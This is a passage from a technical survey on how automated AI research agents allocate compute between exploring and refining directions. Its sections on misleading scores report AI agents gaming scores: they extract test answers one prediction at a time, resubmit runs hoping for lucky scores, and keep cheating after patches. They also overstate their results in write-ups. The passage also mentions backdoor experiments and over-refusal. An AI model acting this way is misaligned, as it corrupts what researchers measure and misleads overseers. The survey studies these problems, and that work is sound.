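where $x$ is the task, $\mathcal{P}_t$ the plans written so far, $\mathcal{H}_t$ the record of results and costs, and $B - U_t$ the budget left. The agent can write or revise plans, carry one out, or stop. The goal is the highest expected value of the best score at the end. Because the remaining budget is part of the situation, two agents with identical results may do best to make different choices.

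PrimeScientist searches a tree of written research plans. A plan sets out a research question or a proposed change and how to test it. One agent, the reflector, writes the plans, and a coding agent carries them out. Each round goes like this:

1. Start at the root and choose a child at random, with better branches more likely. Repeat until reaching a plan that is ready for work.
2. If nobody has tested the plan, the coding agent runs it and records the score.
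3. If the plan already has a score, the reflector reads the results and adds up to three new plans below it, each with an estimate between 0 and 1 of how well it will do.
4. If a new result falls more than 0.05 below the value of its parent's branch, the search never selects that plan again. Otherwise the result updates the averages of the branches above it.

A good idea can therefore wait in the tree without using up an experiment. The chance of choosing a tested branch with average score $Q$ is proportional to

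$$Q^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \min\left(\frac{1}{r}, 10\right),$$

where $r$ is the fraction of the budget left. An untested plan has no average, so the rule uses its parent's value multiplied by the square root of the reflector's estimate. Under a parent worth 0.60, a plan with an estimate of 0.64 counts as 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48.

| Budget left | Exponent | Chance of choosing a 0.6 branch over a 0.5 branch | Chance of choosing the untested plan over a tested one worth 0.6 |
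|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 55% | 44% |
| 50% | 2 | 59% | 39% |
| 25% | 4 | 67% | 29% |
| 10% or less | 10 | 86% | 10% |

Most of the concentration comes late. Halfway through the budget, the better branch still gets only 59% of the choices.

The formula depends on the ratio between scores, so it works poorly for tasks where every score is high. If the branches average 0.96 and 0.95, the better one gets only 53% of the choices even at the end. A team could instead apply the rule to the error rate, since halving the errors is a large change in ratio, or rescale the scores as MARS and AIRA do.

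### How well the rule worked

On the 12 FIRE-Bench tasks, PrimeScientist averaged 0.774 and autoresearch 0.702. One task accounts for much of the gap, and without it the averages are 0.753 and 0.727. On the eight AutoLab tasks, the averages were 0.482 and 0.443, but the whole difference comes from one task on which autoresearch scored zero for missing an accuracy threshold.

Those comparisons test the plan tree and the schedule together. To test the schedule alone, Yu and colleagues changed only how the search chose its next plan.

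| Selection rule | GPT-5, eight tasks | GPT-5-mini, six tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent tied to the budget | 0.598 | 0.537 |
| Greedy | 0.563 | not tested |
| UCT with $C = \sqrt{2}$ | 0.551 | not tested |
| Exponent fixed at 10 | not tested | 0.507 |
| Exponent fixed at 3 | not tested | 0.452 |
| Random | 0.546 | 0.502 |

The GPT-5 results come from one search per task and rule. With GPT-5-mini, the budget-based rule had three searches per task and each alternative had two.

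The most consistent result is the budget-based rule's advantage over UCT. The budget-based rule did better on seven of the eight tasks and tied on the other. If the two rules were equally good, it would do better on all seven untied tasks only one time in 128. But UCT was a weak baseline because it used the textbook constant, which explores too much on short runs.

The evidence against a fixed exponent is much weaker. An exponent of 3 did worse than both 10 and 0 (random choice), which is odd if the exponent has a smooth effect, and suggests that luck played a large part. On one task, speeding up a key-value store, the two searches with the exponent fixed at 10 scored roughly 0.65 and 0.26. Without that task, the budget-based rule's lead over the fixed exponent of 10 shrinks from 0.030 to 0.009.

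Yu and colleagues also compared PrimeScientist with autoresearch at four budgets on three AutoLab tasks. With 250,000 tokens, autoresearch averaged 0.28 and PrimeScientist 0.25, and with 500,000 tokens the gap was slightly wider. At 750,000 and one million tokens, they were about equal. This pattern is expected because a single round of planning can use more than 250,000 tokens, leaving little or none of the smallest budget for carrying out the plans.

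### Refining first and exploring after a stall

The opposite schedule starts with greedy search and explores only when progress stops. Its best support comes from FML-bench, a benchmark that Zou and colleagues released in May 2026. The benchmark's 18 tasks start from published research code in areas such as privacy, fairness and continual learning (learning new things without forgetting old ones). Six agents, all using the same code editor and testing software, tried each task three times, which made 324 runs of 100 steps each.

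The score is the improvement over the starting code on held-out test data, usually as a fraction of the range between the worst and best possible results. The win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons in which an agent did strictly better. Zou and colleagues later added a seventh agent of their own, AdaptiveSearch.

| Agent | Type of search | Mean improvement | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
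| AdaptiveSearch | Greedy, then branching after a stall | 0.208 | 58.6% |
| AI Scientist-v2 | Best-first tree search | 0.193 | 56.2% |
| autoresearch | Greedy | 0.192 | 56.2% |
| AIDE | Tree search | 0.178 | 49.4% |
| OpenEvolve | Evolutionary search | 0.151 | 52.8% |
| AI Scientist (original) | Separate ideas, one after another | 0.132 | 40.4% |
| AIRA | UCT | 0.132 | 28.4% |

Greedy search scored almost the same as the best, far more elaborate tree search. Zou and colleagues think the similar scores obscure a difference between two kinds of task. When opportunities are dense, small changes to the code often improve the score, so a greedy agent can build up gains one at a time. Most small changes fail when opportunities are sparse, and progress then needs a different approach, which a greedy agent tends to discard after one try.

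The tasks were divided into two equal groups, dense and sparse, by how much improvement the agents had found relative to how far the code had moved from the original. Autoresearch ranked first of the seven agents on the dense tasks, averaging 0.349, but sixth on the sparse ones, averaging 0.035. AdaptiveSearch averaged 0.345 on the dense tasks and 0.071 on the sparse ones, so its whole advantage over autoresearch came from the sparse tasks.

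This fits the explanation, but the grouping is partly circular, because a task counts as dense if the agents improved a lot on it. The grouping also can't be known until the agents have been run. AI Scientist-v2 averaged 0.067 on the nine sparse tasks, but nearly all of its lead over autoresearch came from two of them, and autoresearch did better on three of the other seven.

### How AdaptiveSearch decides to switch

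AdaptiveSearch behaves exactly like autoresearch until its best validation score has improved by no more than 0.025, on the same 0-to-1 scale, over the previous 50 steps. It then switches permanently to branching:

1. Start up to three branches from the best versions of the code so far. With 30 or fewer steps left, start two, and with 15 or fewer, start one.
2. Require the first idea in each branch to work by a different mechanism from the others. Changing a setting doesn't count.
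3. Give the branches turns in strict rotation, and let each one keep only changes that improve its own best score.

The rule needs 50 steps of history, so it uses greedy search for at least half of a 100-step run. If greedy search gains less than 0.025 in total, the rule switches to exploration at the first check. On the hardest tasks, AdaptiveSearch therefore works more like a fixed schedule that explores in the second half than like an agent that detects when it is stuck.

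AdaptiveSearch's lead of 0.015 over AI Scientist-v2 is also small. AI Scientist-v2's three runs on one continual-learning task differed so much that this task alone adds a standard error of about 0.011 to its overall average. Zou and colleagues designed AdaptiveSearch after seeing how the other agents had done on the same 18 tasks, and its later guidance uses a measurement from those runs. It needs a test on new tasks to show how much the switch helps.

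### How long a stall has to last

A streak of failures can be bad luck. If one attempt in 35 helps, as in Karpathy's run, a direction that is still productive has a 75% chance of failing ten times in a row and a 23% chance of failing 50 times in a row. The agent would have to wait for 104 failures in a row before giving up to keep the chance of abandoning a productive direction below 5%. If one attempt in five helps, 14 are enough.

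The right time to wait before treating a direction as stalled depends on how often it has been producing improvements, so AdaptiveSearch's 50 steps are too many for some tasks and too few for others. A stall test also needs to ignore improvements below a minimum size. Cai and colleagues dropped their stall test partly because tiny improvements kept resetting the timer.

*SpecEvo* (2026) avoids a sudden switch by using two timers. One counts the evaluations since the last new best program, and the other counts those since any program was good enough to enter the archive. The stall signal is

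$$s = \max\left\{\min\left(\frac{t_{\text{best}}}{100}, 1\right), \min\left(\frac{t_{\text{archive}}}{20}, 1\right)\right\}.$$

As $s$ rises from 0 to 1, the search draws more often on lower-ranked programs. After 30 evaluations without a new best and four without a new archive entry, $s$ is 0.3. $s$ therefore rises more slowly when the search is still finding useful variety than when it is finding nothing.

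*AdaEvolve* (2026) uses the size of recent gains instead. For each island of programs, it keeps a running average $G$ of squared percentage improvements and explores with probability

$$0.1 + \frac{0.6}{1 + \sqrt{G}},$$

leaving out a tiny constant. The idea is to explore 10% of the time when an island is doing well and 70% when it has stalled. In practice, the formula rarely goes near 10%. An island that improved by 10% on every single attempt would still explore 65% of the time, and it would have to double its score on every attempt to bring the share down to 40%.

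Replacing the formula with a fixed exploring share of 30% lowered the average score from 2.629 to 2.591 on circle packing and from 0.718 to 0.681 on a signal-processing task, with three runs of each. The formula probably kept the share above 60% for most of the run, so the test may mainly show that 30% was too little.

### Whether a wider search predicts success

The first version of FML-bench, which Zou and colleagues posted in October 2025, supported the idea that exploring more is generally better. It had eight tasks and three agents, and on five of the tasks, runs whose code varied more tended to score better.

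The 2026 version uses the same measure of variety, the average distance of each attempt's code from the run's midpoint. Over 324 runs, the correlation between this distance and the final score was only 0.09, which could easily be chance. The correlation between the number of distinct groups of solutions and the final score was 0.01.

A flaw in the earlier comparison may explain the change. One of its three agents, Anthropic's Claude Code, usually stopped early and completed 7% of its steps on average. An agent that stops that early has little chance to write varied or good code, so variety and success would be correlated even if neither caused the other. The agents also used different language models. In the newer study, all agents used the same model and the same 100-step budget.

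In the newer study, agents did slightly better when they moved further from the starting code and kept to fewer kinds of change. Both links were weak, and neither was significant within the dense tasks or the sparse tasks alone, so they may reflect differences between the two groups of tasks.

### Combining the two schedules

A schedule based only on budget doesn't respond when the search stalls, and a trigger based only on stalls can start a new direction too late to finish it. *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility* (2026) combines remaining budget and recent progress in one controller. Poor recent progress widens the search, but the effect shrinks as the budget runs out. A stall with 80% of the budget left therefore leads to much more exploration than one with 5% left.

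*MLEvolve* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2026) combines a gradual shift with stall triggers in an agent for machine-learning competitions. At each step, the agent either selects a node by UCT or picks one of the best programs found anywhere in the tree. The chance of using UCT starts at 100% and falls over time to a minimum above zero. When the agent picks from the best programs, the top one is twice as likely as the second and three times as likely as the third.

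When a branch stalls, the agent reviews what has and hasn't worked in it, and later in the run it can also use ideas from other branches. If the whole search stalls, the agent combines ideas from several branches into a new one. The search narrowed as intended, from the equivalent of 4.8 equally active branches early on to 2.8 later, by the entropy measure from the section on parallel agents. Standard Monte Carlo tree search stayed near 4.3.

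MLEvolve won medals in 65.3% of its runs on MLE-bench in half the usual time, the best result in the comparison, although most of the other agents used older language models. On a subset of 22 competitions, replacing its search method with standard tree search cut the medal rate from 82% to 68%, a difference of three competitions. That change removed the gradual shift, the stall triggers and the borrowing between branches together. When Du and colleagues tested the parts separately, reviewing a branch's own history mattered most, so the schedule itself may account for only a small part of the gain.

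### When each schedule should win

Exploring early makes sense when a few attempts are enough to tell a good direction from a bad one, and when work on one direction doesn't help with the others, so time spent refining the wrong one is wasted. Exploring early works badly when good directions start slowly, because early tests rank them too low.

Refining first is better when small changes often help and the improvements, such as a faster data pipeline or a fixed bug, remain useful after the agent changes direction. It also suits an agent whose first idea is usually reasonable, since a greedy start then does little harm.

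A stall test fails most seriously when the leading direction keeps improving slowly. If that direction gains 0.001 per step, twice the rate below which AdaptiveSearch would switch, then after 100 steps it has gained 0.10 and the agent has never explored, even if another direction would have gained 0.30 in 20 steps. No stall test can detect this, because it measures only the direction already in use.

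A short initial round of exploration is probably worthwhile even for a team that prefers to refine first. Three attempts on each of five directions would use 15% of a 100-attempt budget. This could reveal a much better alternative, though it won't reliably identify the best direction. With a budget of fewer than 50 attempts, a team has to plan its exploration in advance, because a rule that triggers exploration after 50 attempts without improvement would never take effect.

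### When a failed direction becomes workable

Both schedules assume that a direction's past results remain a fair guide to its value. But a direction that failed in March because the agent couldn't write the code may work in September with a stronger model. New data, faster hardware or a discovery in another direction can also make a failed direction work.

A team can easily notice a decline in its leading direction because it works on that direction every day, but it won't notice that a shelved direction has improved until someone tries it again.

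Ordinary bandit rules retest directions that look worse too rarely. For directions that succeed 40% and 60% of the time, the theoretical minimum from Lai and Robbins is about 28 attempts on the worse one between the 1,000th and the 10,000th attempt, or one in every 320. If the worse direction becomes the better one during that time, a rule near this minimum could take thousands of attempts to detect the change. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008) proves that any rule whose regret grows only logarithmically when payoffs are fixed can have regret of at least the order of $T/\log T$ over $T$ attempts when payoffs change suddenly. Such a rule is efficient under fixed payoffs because it rarely tests directions that look worse, but this also makes it slow to notice when one improves.

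One remedy is to give old evidence less weight. After each new attempt, Discounted UCB multiplies the weight of every earlier attempt by a number $\gamma$ slightly below 1. With $\gamma = 0.98$, an attempt loses half its weight after 34 more attempts, and five failures from 100 attempts ago together count as about two-thirds of one failure. A direction's exploration bonus rises as its past attempts lose weight, so the rule eventually tries it again. AdaEvolve similarly discounts old gains, so that an island with an early breakthrough doesn't keep receiving compute after it has stopped improving.

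Sliding-window UCB ignores everything older than the last $\tau$ attempts. Its index for direction $i$ is

$$\bar{x}_i(\tau) + B\sqrt{\frac{\xi \ln(\min(t, \tau))}{N_i(\tau)}},$$

where $\bar{x}_i(\tau)$ and $N_i(\tau)$ are the direction's average score and number of attempts within the window, and $B$ and $\xi$ set the size of the bonus. If a direction has no attempts in the window, its bonus is infinite and the rule must try it. According to *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015), the sliding window did slightly better than discounting in tests, and both did far better than plain UCB1 when payoffs changed.

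By forgetting old results, the rule also discards good evidence about directions that haven't changed. With a window of 50 attempts and five shelved directions, it has to retry each of them about once every 50 attempts, so at least 10% of the budget goes to directions that have already failed.

### Scheduled retests

A research team often knows when the change happens. If the team switches to a stronger model on Monday, it can retest its shelved directions that day and leave them alone for the rest of the month.

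*Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (2019) gives a related reason to drop constant retesting. If all options change at once, a change in the one already in use is enough to show that the others need retesting. A new model is close to this case because it affects every direction at the same time, though not equally.

Recording why a direction failed can help researchers decide what to retest. If the code kept crashing or the runs timed out, a better coding agent might fix the problem. If the experiment ran properly and the idea made no difference, a new model is less likely to help. Scores alone don't show which of these happened, and PrimeScientist's pruning rule would permanently exclude the direction in either case.

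### Reserving a floor

When changes are hard to see, a team can reserve a minimum share of the budget for directions that currently look worse. *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (2025) argues that most good bandit rules need this kind of forced exploration if payoffs can change, because otherwise they collect too little data on the weaker options to detect an improvement.

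Suppose a team has 200 attempts and reserves 10% of them for five shelved directions. That gives each direction four tries. If one of them has become workable and now succeeds 30% of the time, the chance of at least one success in four tries is

$$1 - 0.7^4 \approx 76\%.$$

This assumes that the direction was already workable when the run began. If it becomes workable halfway through, only two of its four tries come after the change, and the chance falls to 51%. A team that knew when the change would happen could make all 20 tries right after it and keep the 76% chance.

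The floor takes 20 attempts away from the leading direction. If that direction succeeds 20% of the time and none of the shelved directions has become workable, the team loses four of an expected 40 successes. If one shelved direction has been workable from the start, and the team moves to it after its first success, the team gains about seven successes on average. So in this example the floor raises the expected number of successes only if there is at least a 35% chance that one of the five shelved directions has become workable.

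That standard is hard to meet in a single run of a few days, during which the language model and the data usually stay the same. It is easier to meet over a year of work, with several new models and hundreds of shelved ideas.

Theory also suggests using a smaller exploring share for longer runs, rather than a constant percentage. In *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits*, the number of forced exploration attempts grows roughly with $\sqrt{A \Upsilon T}$, where $A$ is the number of options, $\Upsilon$ the number of changes and $T$ the total number of attempts. For six directions and one change, ignoring constants, this is about 35 attempts out of 200 (17%), but only about 350 out of 20,000 (1.7%). A fixed 10% share would use 2,000 attempts in the longer run.

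*Diminishing Exploration* (Li, Hsieh and Huang, 2024) proposes an exploration floor that shrinks while nothing changes and can be set without knowing the number of changes in advance. In the paper's simulations, it generally had lower regret than a constant floor. A research team using this approach would retest shelved directions often after a new model arrives, then less often as negative results accumulate.

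Some projects don't need a floor. If a direction's payoff can only fall, as when the easy improvements run out and nothing else changes, a shelved direction can't improve. A rule that already explores heavily doesn't need a floor either. For example, UCT with the textbook constant returns to weak branches so often in a short run that a 10% floor would rarely make a difference.

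## Scores that mislead the allocation

An allocation rule can only be as good as the scores it uses. Bandits, pruning and tree search all send more compute to whatever scores well, even if a high score came from luck or cheating.

### Luck and the winner's curse

Suppose 20 equally good directions get one attempt each, and luck makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.05. On average, the leader will look about 0.09 better than it is, or about 0.13 better if there are 100 directions. This is called the winner's curse, and it happens because choosing the highest of many noisy scores favours lucky ones. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge the problem in their August 2026 study, in which agents tried to train unwanted behaviours out of small models. The best method for each behaviour had the highest of roughly 150 scores, so its score is probably too high.

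Luck also makes greedy search reject real improvements. After 20 scores from equally good versions of the code, the highest score is about 0.09 too high. A change that raises the true score by 0.05 then has less than a one in four chance of beating it.

One correction is shrinkage, which moves each direction's average score towards the average of all directions. The less evidence a direction has, the further its score moves:

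$$\hat{\mu}_i = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n_i}\,(\bar{x}_i - m).$$

Here $\bar{x}_i$ is the direction's average over $n_i$ attempts, $m$ is the average of all directions, $\sigma$ is the noise in a single score, and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the directions' true averages.

Suppose $m$ is 0.60 and both $\sigma$ and $\tau$ are 0.05. Direction A scored 0.70 on its only attempt, while direction B averaged 0.68 over four. Shrinkage lowers A's estimate to 0.65 and B's to 0.66, so B now ranks first. If the directions were all equally good, $\tau$ would be zero and every estimate would be 0.60.

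A team can estimate $\sigma$ by running the same code several times. If $\sigma$ is 0.05 and the scores of 20 directions with one attempt each have a standard deviation of 0.07, the variance of the directions' true averages is about $0.07^2 - 0.05^2$, so their standard deviation $\tau$ is about 0.05.

After one attempt, a breakthrough looks the same as a fluke, and shrinkage lowers both scores. A team can tell them apart by running fresh tests before making a large commitment and ignoring the old scores. If it gives the top five directions four new attempts each, the best of the five will look only about 0.03 too good, even if all five are equal. These tests take 20 attempts, far fewer than the hundreds the team might otherwise commit to the wrong direction.

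When runs are very short, a team can repeat them far more times. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports a contest between language models to train an image classifier quickly, in which each score comes from 200 runs. With noise of 0.05 per run, 200 runs would cut the standard error to about 0.004.

A retest should also use new test questions where possible, because if the old questions happened to favor a method, they will favor it again. The benchmarks in the August study had about 200 questions on average. For a model that gets half of them right, the choice of questions alone gives its score a standard error of 3.5 percentage points.

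### Gaming the score

Agents can also raise a score without doing the work it is meant to measure. Wen and colleagues found several examples in the weak-to-strong study, whose agents were supposed to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The agents found that the most common answer to a maths problem was often correct. On coding problems, they grouped the solutions by which language model had written them and worked out which groups contained more correct ones. They also wrote and ran tests to check the solutions directly, bypassing both the weak and strong models.

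Unlimited submissions made further tricks possible. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the luckiest one and used it to train the next generation, so the winner's curse grew with each generation. Agents also extracted the correct answers for the five test examples they were least sure about by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether their score, the PGR, rose.

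None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and continued to cheat.

An allocation rule makes the damage worse because an exploit looks like an excellent direction and so gets more compute. Suppose a legitimate direction scores 0.5 and an exploit scores 0.8. Under PrimeScientist's rule, which weights high scores more heavily as the budget runs out, the exploit is chosen 62% of the time at the start, 72% halfway through and 99% at the end. Successive halving would cut legitimate directions and give their compute to the exploit. If the agents share a forum, others can also copy the exploit.

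Spending a larger share of compute on exploration does not protect against misleading scores, because a wider search also finds more exploits. If 2% of directions contain an exploit, a team that tests 50 directions has a 64% chance of finding at least one. If the team finds one and then picks the direction with the highest score, it will probably pick the exploit.

Scores can also be misleadingly low. Wen and colleagues give the example of an idea that fails because its training becomes unstable. A search that uses only scores might abandon the whole direction, but an agent that reads the training logs could fix the settings and try again.

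### Transfer to new data

Testing a method on new data can expose an exploit, but only if the new data lacks the pattern the exploit relies on. Wen and colleagues' maths and coding tests included harder questions or questions from another source, but methods that exploited patterns in the data did well on those too.

The main experiment therefore used a dataset of chat replies that was harder to game. The researchers then tried two of the winning methods on maths and coding. The best method worked on both. The other worked only on maths, because it relied on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much less accurate on coding.

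The researchers also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the system that trains Anthropic's own products. The method had a PGR of 0.78 in the original experiment but improved results by only 0.5 points here, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect that their way of getting the model's opinions was too crude, and they did not test richer ones. Until someone does, the original score is little help in deciding how much production compute the method deserves.

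### Noisy scores, saturated scores and written reports

Another research group ran teams of four to six Claude agents on three alignment tasks in 2026, with very different results. In the first run, the agents taught a model sets of made-up associations, such as red with dogs and triangles. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. But one agent had decided that the score was mostly noise, and it made more than ten submissions in a row with nearly identical settings, hoping that one would score well by chance.

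In the second run, the agents had to give a model a backdoor (a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input) that would survive further training. Their scores reached the maximum almost immediately, so no allocation rule could have used them after that to choose between directions. The agents wrote harder tests of their own and used them to find a method that worked, which made this the most successful of the three runs.

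The agents in the third run had to write a blog post arguing for a given conclusion, with language models as judges. The same text could score 3.0 or 5.75. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed, because the agents kept resubmitting it until they got a high score. The researchers asked for new ideas, changed the scoring and supplied a different draft, but the agents soon went back to resubmitting. Repeats of the second and third runs had similar results, so the behaviour was probably due more to the scoring than to chance.

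Agents' reports can be just as misleading as their scores. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent human paper they had not seen. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time, and their best result achieved 15% of the human method's gain. The agents overstated their findings in their write-ups, so an allocator that relied on those write-ups would have given weak ideas too much compute.

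### Held-out tests on ten alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner's study suggests that automated research can produce real gains when scores are harder to game. For each of ten alignment failures, agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks at once. The researchers measured how much of the gap a method closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60%.

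The agents submitted trained models instead of predictions and never saw the test questions, so they could not extract answers one at a time. A monitor checked each method's code before training. The researchers also rejected any method that significantly worsened the model's general knowledge, maths or ability to follow instructions. Chen, Wen and Kirchner report these results for the best methods:

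| Alignment failure | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Exploiting a proxy for the real goal (reward hacking) | 96% |
| Deception | 82% |
| Obeying instructions hidden in data (prompt injection) | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Privacy violations | 57% |
| Power seeking | 41% |
| Hallucination | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
| Sycophancy | 26% |

These scores come from the benchmarks that the agents were trying to improve. The better evidence comes from ten held-out benchmarks, one for each failure, which the agents never saw. The top method beat the untrained model on all ten, which would happen about one time in 1,000 if the methods had no effect. The gains also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

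Using several benchmarks appears to have been essential. One team worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, and its best method closed 70.9% of the gap. The same method closed 2.0% of the gap on a second benchmark and made the model worse on a third, widening the gap by 11.9%. Three other teams each worked on one jailbreak benchmark, and their winning methods had almost no average effect on benchmarks those teams hadn't worked on.

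A model can also look safer by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. In a run that tackled ten kinds of unsafe behaviour together, the highest-scoring submission scored 48.0 but failed a check for excessive refusals. The best submission that passed scored 21.6. Without the check, an allocator would have put its remaining compute into the method that made the model less useful.

In all ten main runs, the winning method lowered the model's score for following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was small enough to be noise, so every method still passed the checks, but a drop in all ten runs suggests that the methods did make the model worse at following instructions.

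For two of the failures, the researchers also used Petri to test methods from across the rankings. Petri is an automated audit in which one model invents scenarios to provoke the unwanted behaviour. Its scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| Method's position in the benchmark ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
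| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Best | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Mid-ranked methods did about as well as the top-ranked ones, so the compute spent on getting from the middle to the top might have done more good on another problem. The researchers had only four methods for each failure, so they leave open whether the gains really level off.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent reran the same method to try for a better score. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its problem. The researchers caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

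### Research without a score

Some of the most speculative research produces nothing that a computer can score. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith classifies research by how people can evaluate it. In the easiest cases, they only have to check whether a number went up. In what he calls normal science, they ask whether an experiment was sound and whether an explanation fits the data. In conceptual research, they have no experiment or proof to settle the question, so they have to think and argue about it.

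Carlsmith counts much alignment research as normal science, including experiments on whether models behave deceptively and studies of their internal workings. Conceptual alignment research includes identifying new threats, clarifying what agency is and building an overall argument that a system is safe. Relativity was abstract and a great conceptual advance, but it falls outside his category because people could test it with experiments and mathematics. He is more hopeful about automating empirical work because people have a much better record of agreeing on which empirical research is good.

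An allocator that depends on scores will drift towards measurable work, because a direction with a benchmark can show progress after every attempt, while a conceptual one has no number to put in the formula. A team could have language models rate conceptual work, but those ratings would be the kind of noisy score that the agents writing the blog post exploited. The drift can happen even if everyone on the team thinks conceptual work matters more.

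Carlsmith replies to such worries that empirical research can improve the methods for evaluating everything else. For example, researchers can have one AI argue for a true answer and another for a false one, then measure how often an uninformed judge picks the true one. They can also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps people find them. He concedes that these tests are harder in the fields most like conceptual alignment research, where people agree less about the right answers.

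Wen and colleagues offer another reason not to worry. If agents take over well-specified problems, human researchers have more time for vague and risky ones. A larger share of compute could then go to measurable work without the whole field shifting towards it.

Neither benefit is automatic. Bandit rules reward only an attempt's own score, so a team would have to fund work on evaluation separately.

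### Surprise as a substitute score

Some speculative work produces clear results but has no target to improve. An agent exploring a dataset can test hundreds of hypotheses without any measure of which findings matter. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AUTODISCOVERY*, use surprise as the measure. A finding counts if it changes a language model's mind:

1. An agent proposes a hypothesis about the data and a way to test it.
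2. Before the test, a language model answers several times whether the hypothesis is true.
3. The agent writes the code, runs the test and analyses the result.
4. The language model sees the result and answers the same number of times again.
5. The hypothesis scores 1 if the answers move the model's expected belief across 50%, and 0 otherwise.

As in Thompson sampling, a Beta distribution represents the belief, with "true" answers counted as successes and "false" ones as failures. The second round of answers adds to the first. The size of the surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions,

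$$D_{KL}\big(P(\theta \mid \text{result}) \,\|\, P(\theta)\big),$$

where $\theta$ is the probability that the hypothesis is true.

Suppose the model answers ten times in each round, and eight of its first ten answers are "true". Its expected belief is 9/12, or 75%. If none of the next ten answers is "true", the expected belief falls to 9/22, or 41%, and the finding counts as a surprise. If three are "true", the belief falls only to 12/22, or 55%, and the finding doesn't count.

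The system arranges hypotheses in a tree and uses UCT to choose where to add the next one. A branch's average score is the share of its hypotheses that turned out to be surprising, so more of the budget goes to parts of the tree where surprises have been common. The language model writes each new hypothesis after reading the earlier findings on the same branch.

Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues tested the system on 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics, with 500 hypotheses for each. The system found 5–29% more surprises than the alternatives, which included greedy search and beam search. It did best on 17 of the datasets.

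People with graduate degrees in science and engineering also rated findings from searches guided by four signals. Three of the signals were the language model's direct judgments of whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful.

| Signal guiding the search | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the model's belief | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
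| Model's opinion of surprise | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model's opinion of interest | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model's opinion of usefulness | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Measuring the change in belief was by far the best way to find results that people didn't expect. It was no better at finding results they considered interesting or useful, so this evidence gives a team that cares mainly about usefulness little reason to prefer it.

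### When surprise misleads

A finding can count as surprising simply because the language model lacks an expert's knowledge, or because a bug produced a false result. The original system also ignored its earlier discoveries. Suppose it finds, contrary to the model's predictions, that a species of fish grows longer in warm lakes. If it then finds that the species is also heavier there, it may count a second surprise, although the first finding made the second likely.

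Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, measured how common this is by showing the model the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking what it believed. The average number of surprises in 200 tests fell from 85 to 53. More than half of the original surprises disappeared, but in some cases the earlier findings misled the model and created new surprises. In a separate check, human experts judged that earlier findings were already informative about 13 of 44 surprises in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science.

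The researchers tried the obvious fix of rewarding only results that remain surprising in light of earlier findings, but the search found almost the same number of such results as before. One likely reason is that the reward affected only which branch the system developed. Within that branch, the system still picked at random from a list of untested hypotheses.

The new version of the system therefore picks from the list differently. It skips a hypothesis if earlier findings have already shifted the model's belief in it by more than 20 percentage points. It also favours the hypotheses least similar to those it has already tested. Across five datasets, these changes produced an average of 31% more results that remained surprising.

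## Who decides the split: formulas, models or people

A formula such as Thompson sampling can divide the budget, as can a language model that reads the results or the people who pay for the compute. The choice matters because detecting a lucky or gamed score takes more information than the score itself.

### The case for a formula

A formula takes almost no compute to run, and anyone can check its decisions. If UCB1 gives the next attempt to a weak-looking direction, a researcher can recompute the index to see why. A confident write-up doesn't affect the formula, which is useful because agents overstate their results. A formula can also choose better than a language model, as Thompson sampling did in Ling and colleagues' experiment.

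The drawback is that most formulas use only the score, and someone has to supply it, usually along with the list of directions.

### What a model can add

A language model can read the training logs and tell a bad idea from a bug. While developing their nine-agent system, Wen and colleagues considered two ways of choosing the next idea. One was evolutionary search, which selected and altered ideas according to their PGR and could keep the search varied by favouring neglected directions. The other was to let Claude read the logs, loss curves and predictions and decide. They concluded from development runs that letting Claude decide works better, but this finding was preliminary. They didn't confirm it at full scale and gave no scores for the comparison.

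In the same development runs, agents seemed to allocate compute better without a fixed workflow. When the steps were fixed, agents went from a plan to a full training run even if the idea rested on an untested assumption. Without fixed steps, they tended to design a quick, low-compute test of the assumption first.

Wen and colleagues also argue that a model-led search improves whenever the underlying model does, while a formula stays the same. PrimeScientist combines the two by feeding a model's guesses about untested plans into a formula.

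### AlphaLab's Strategist

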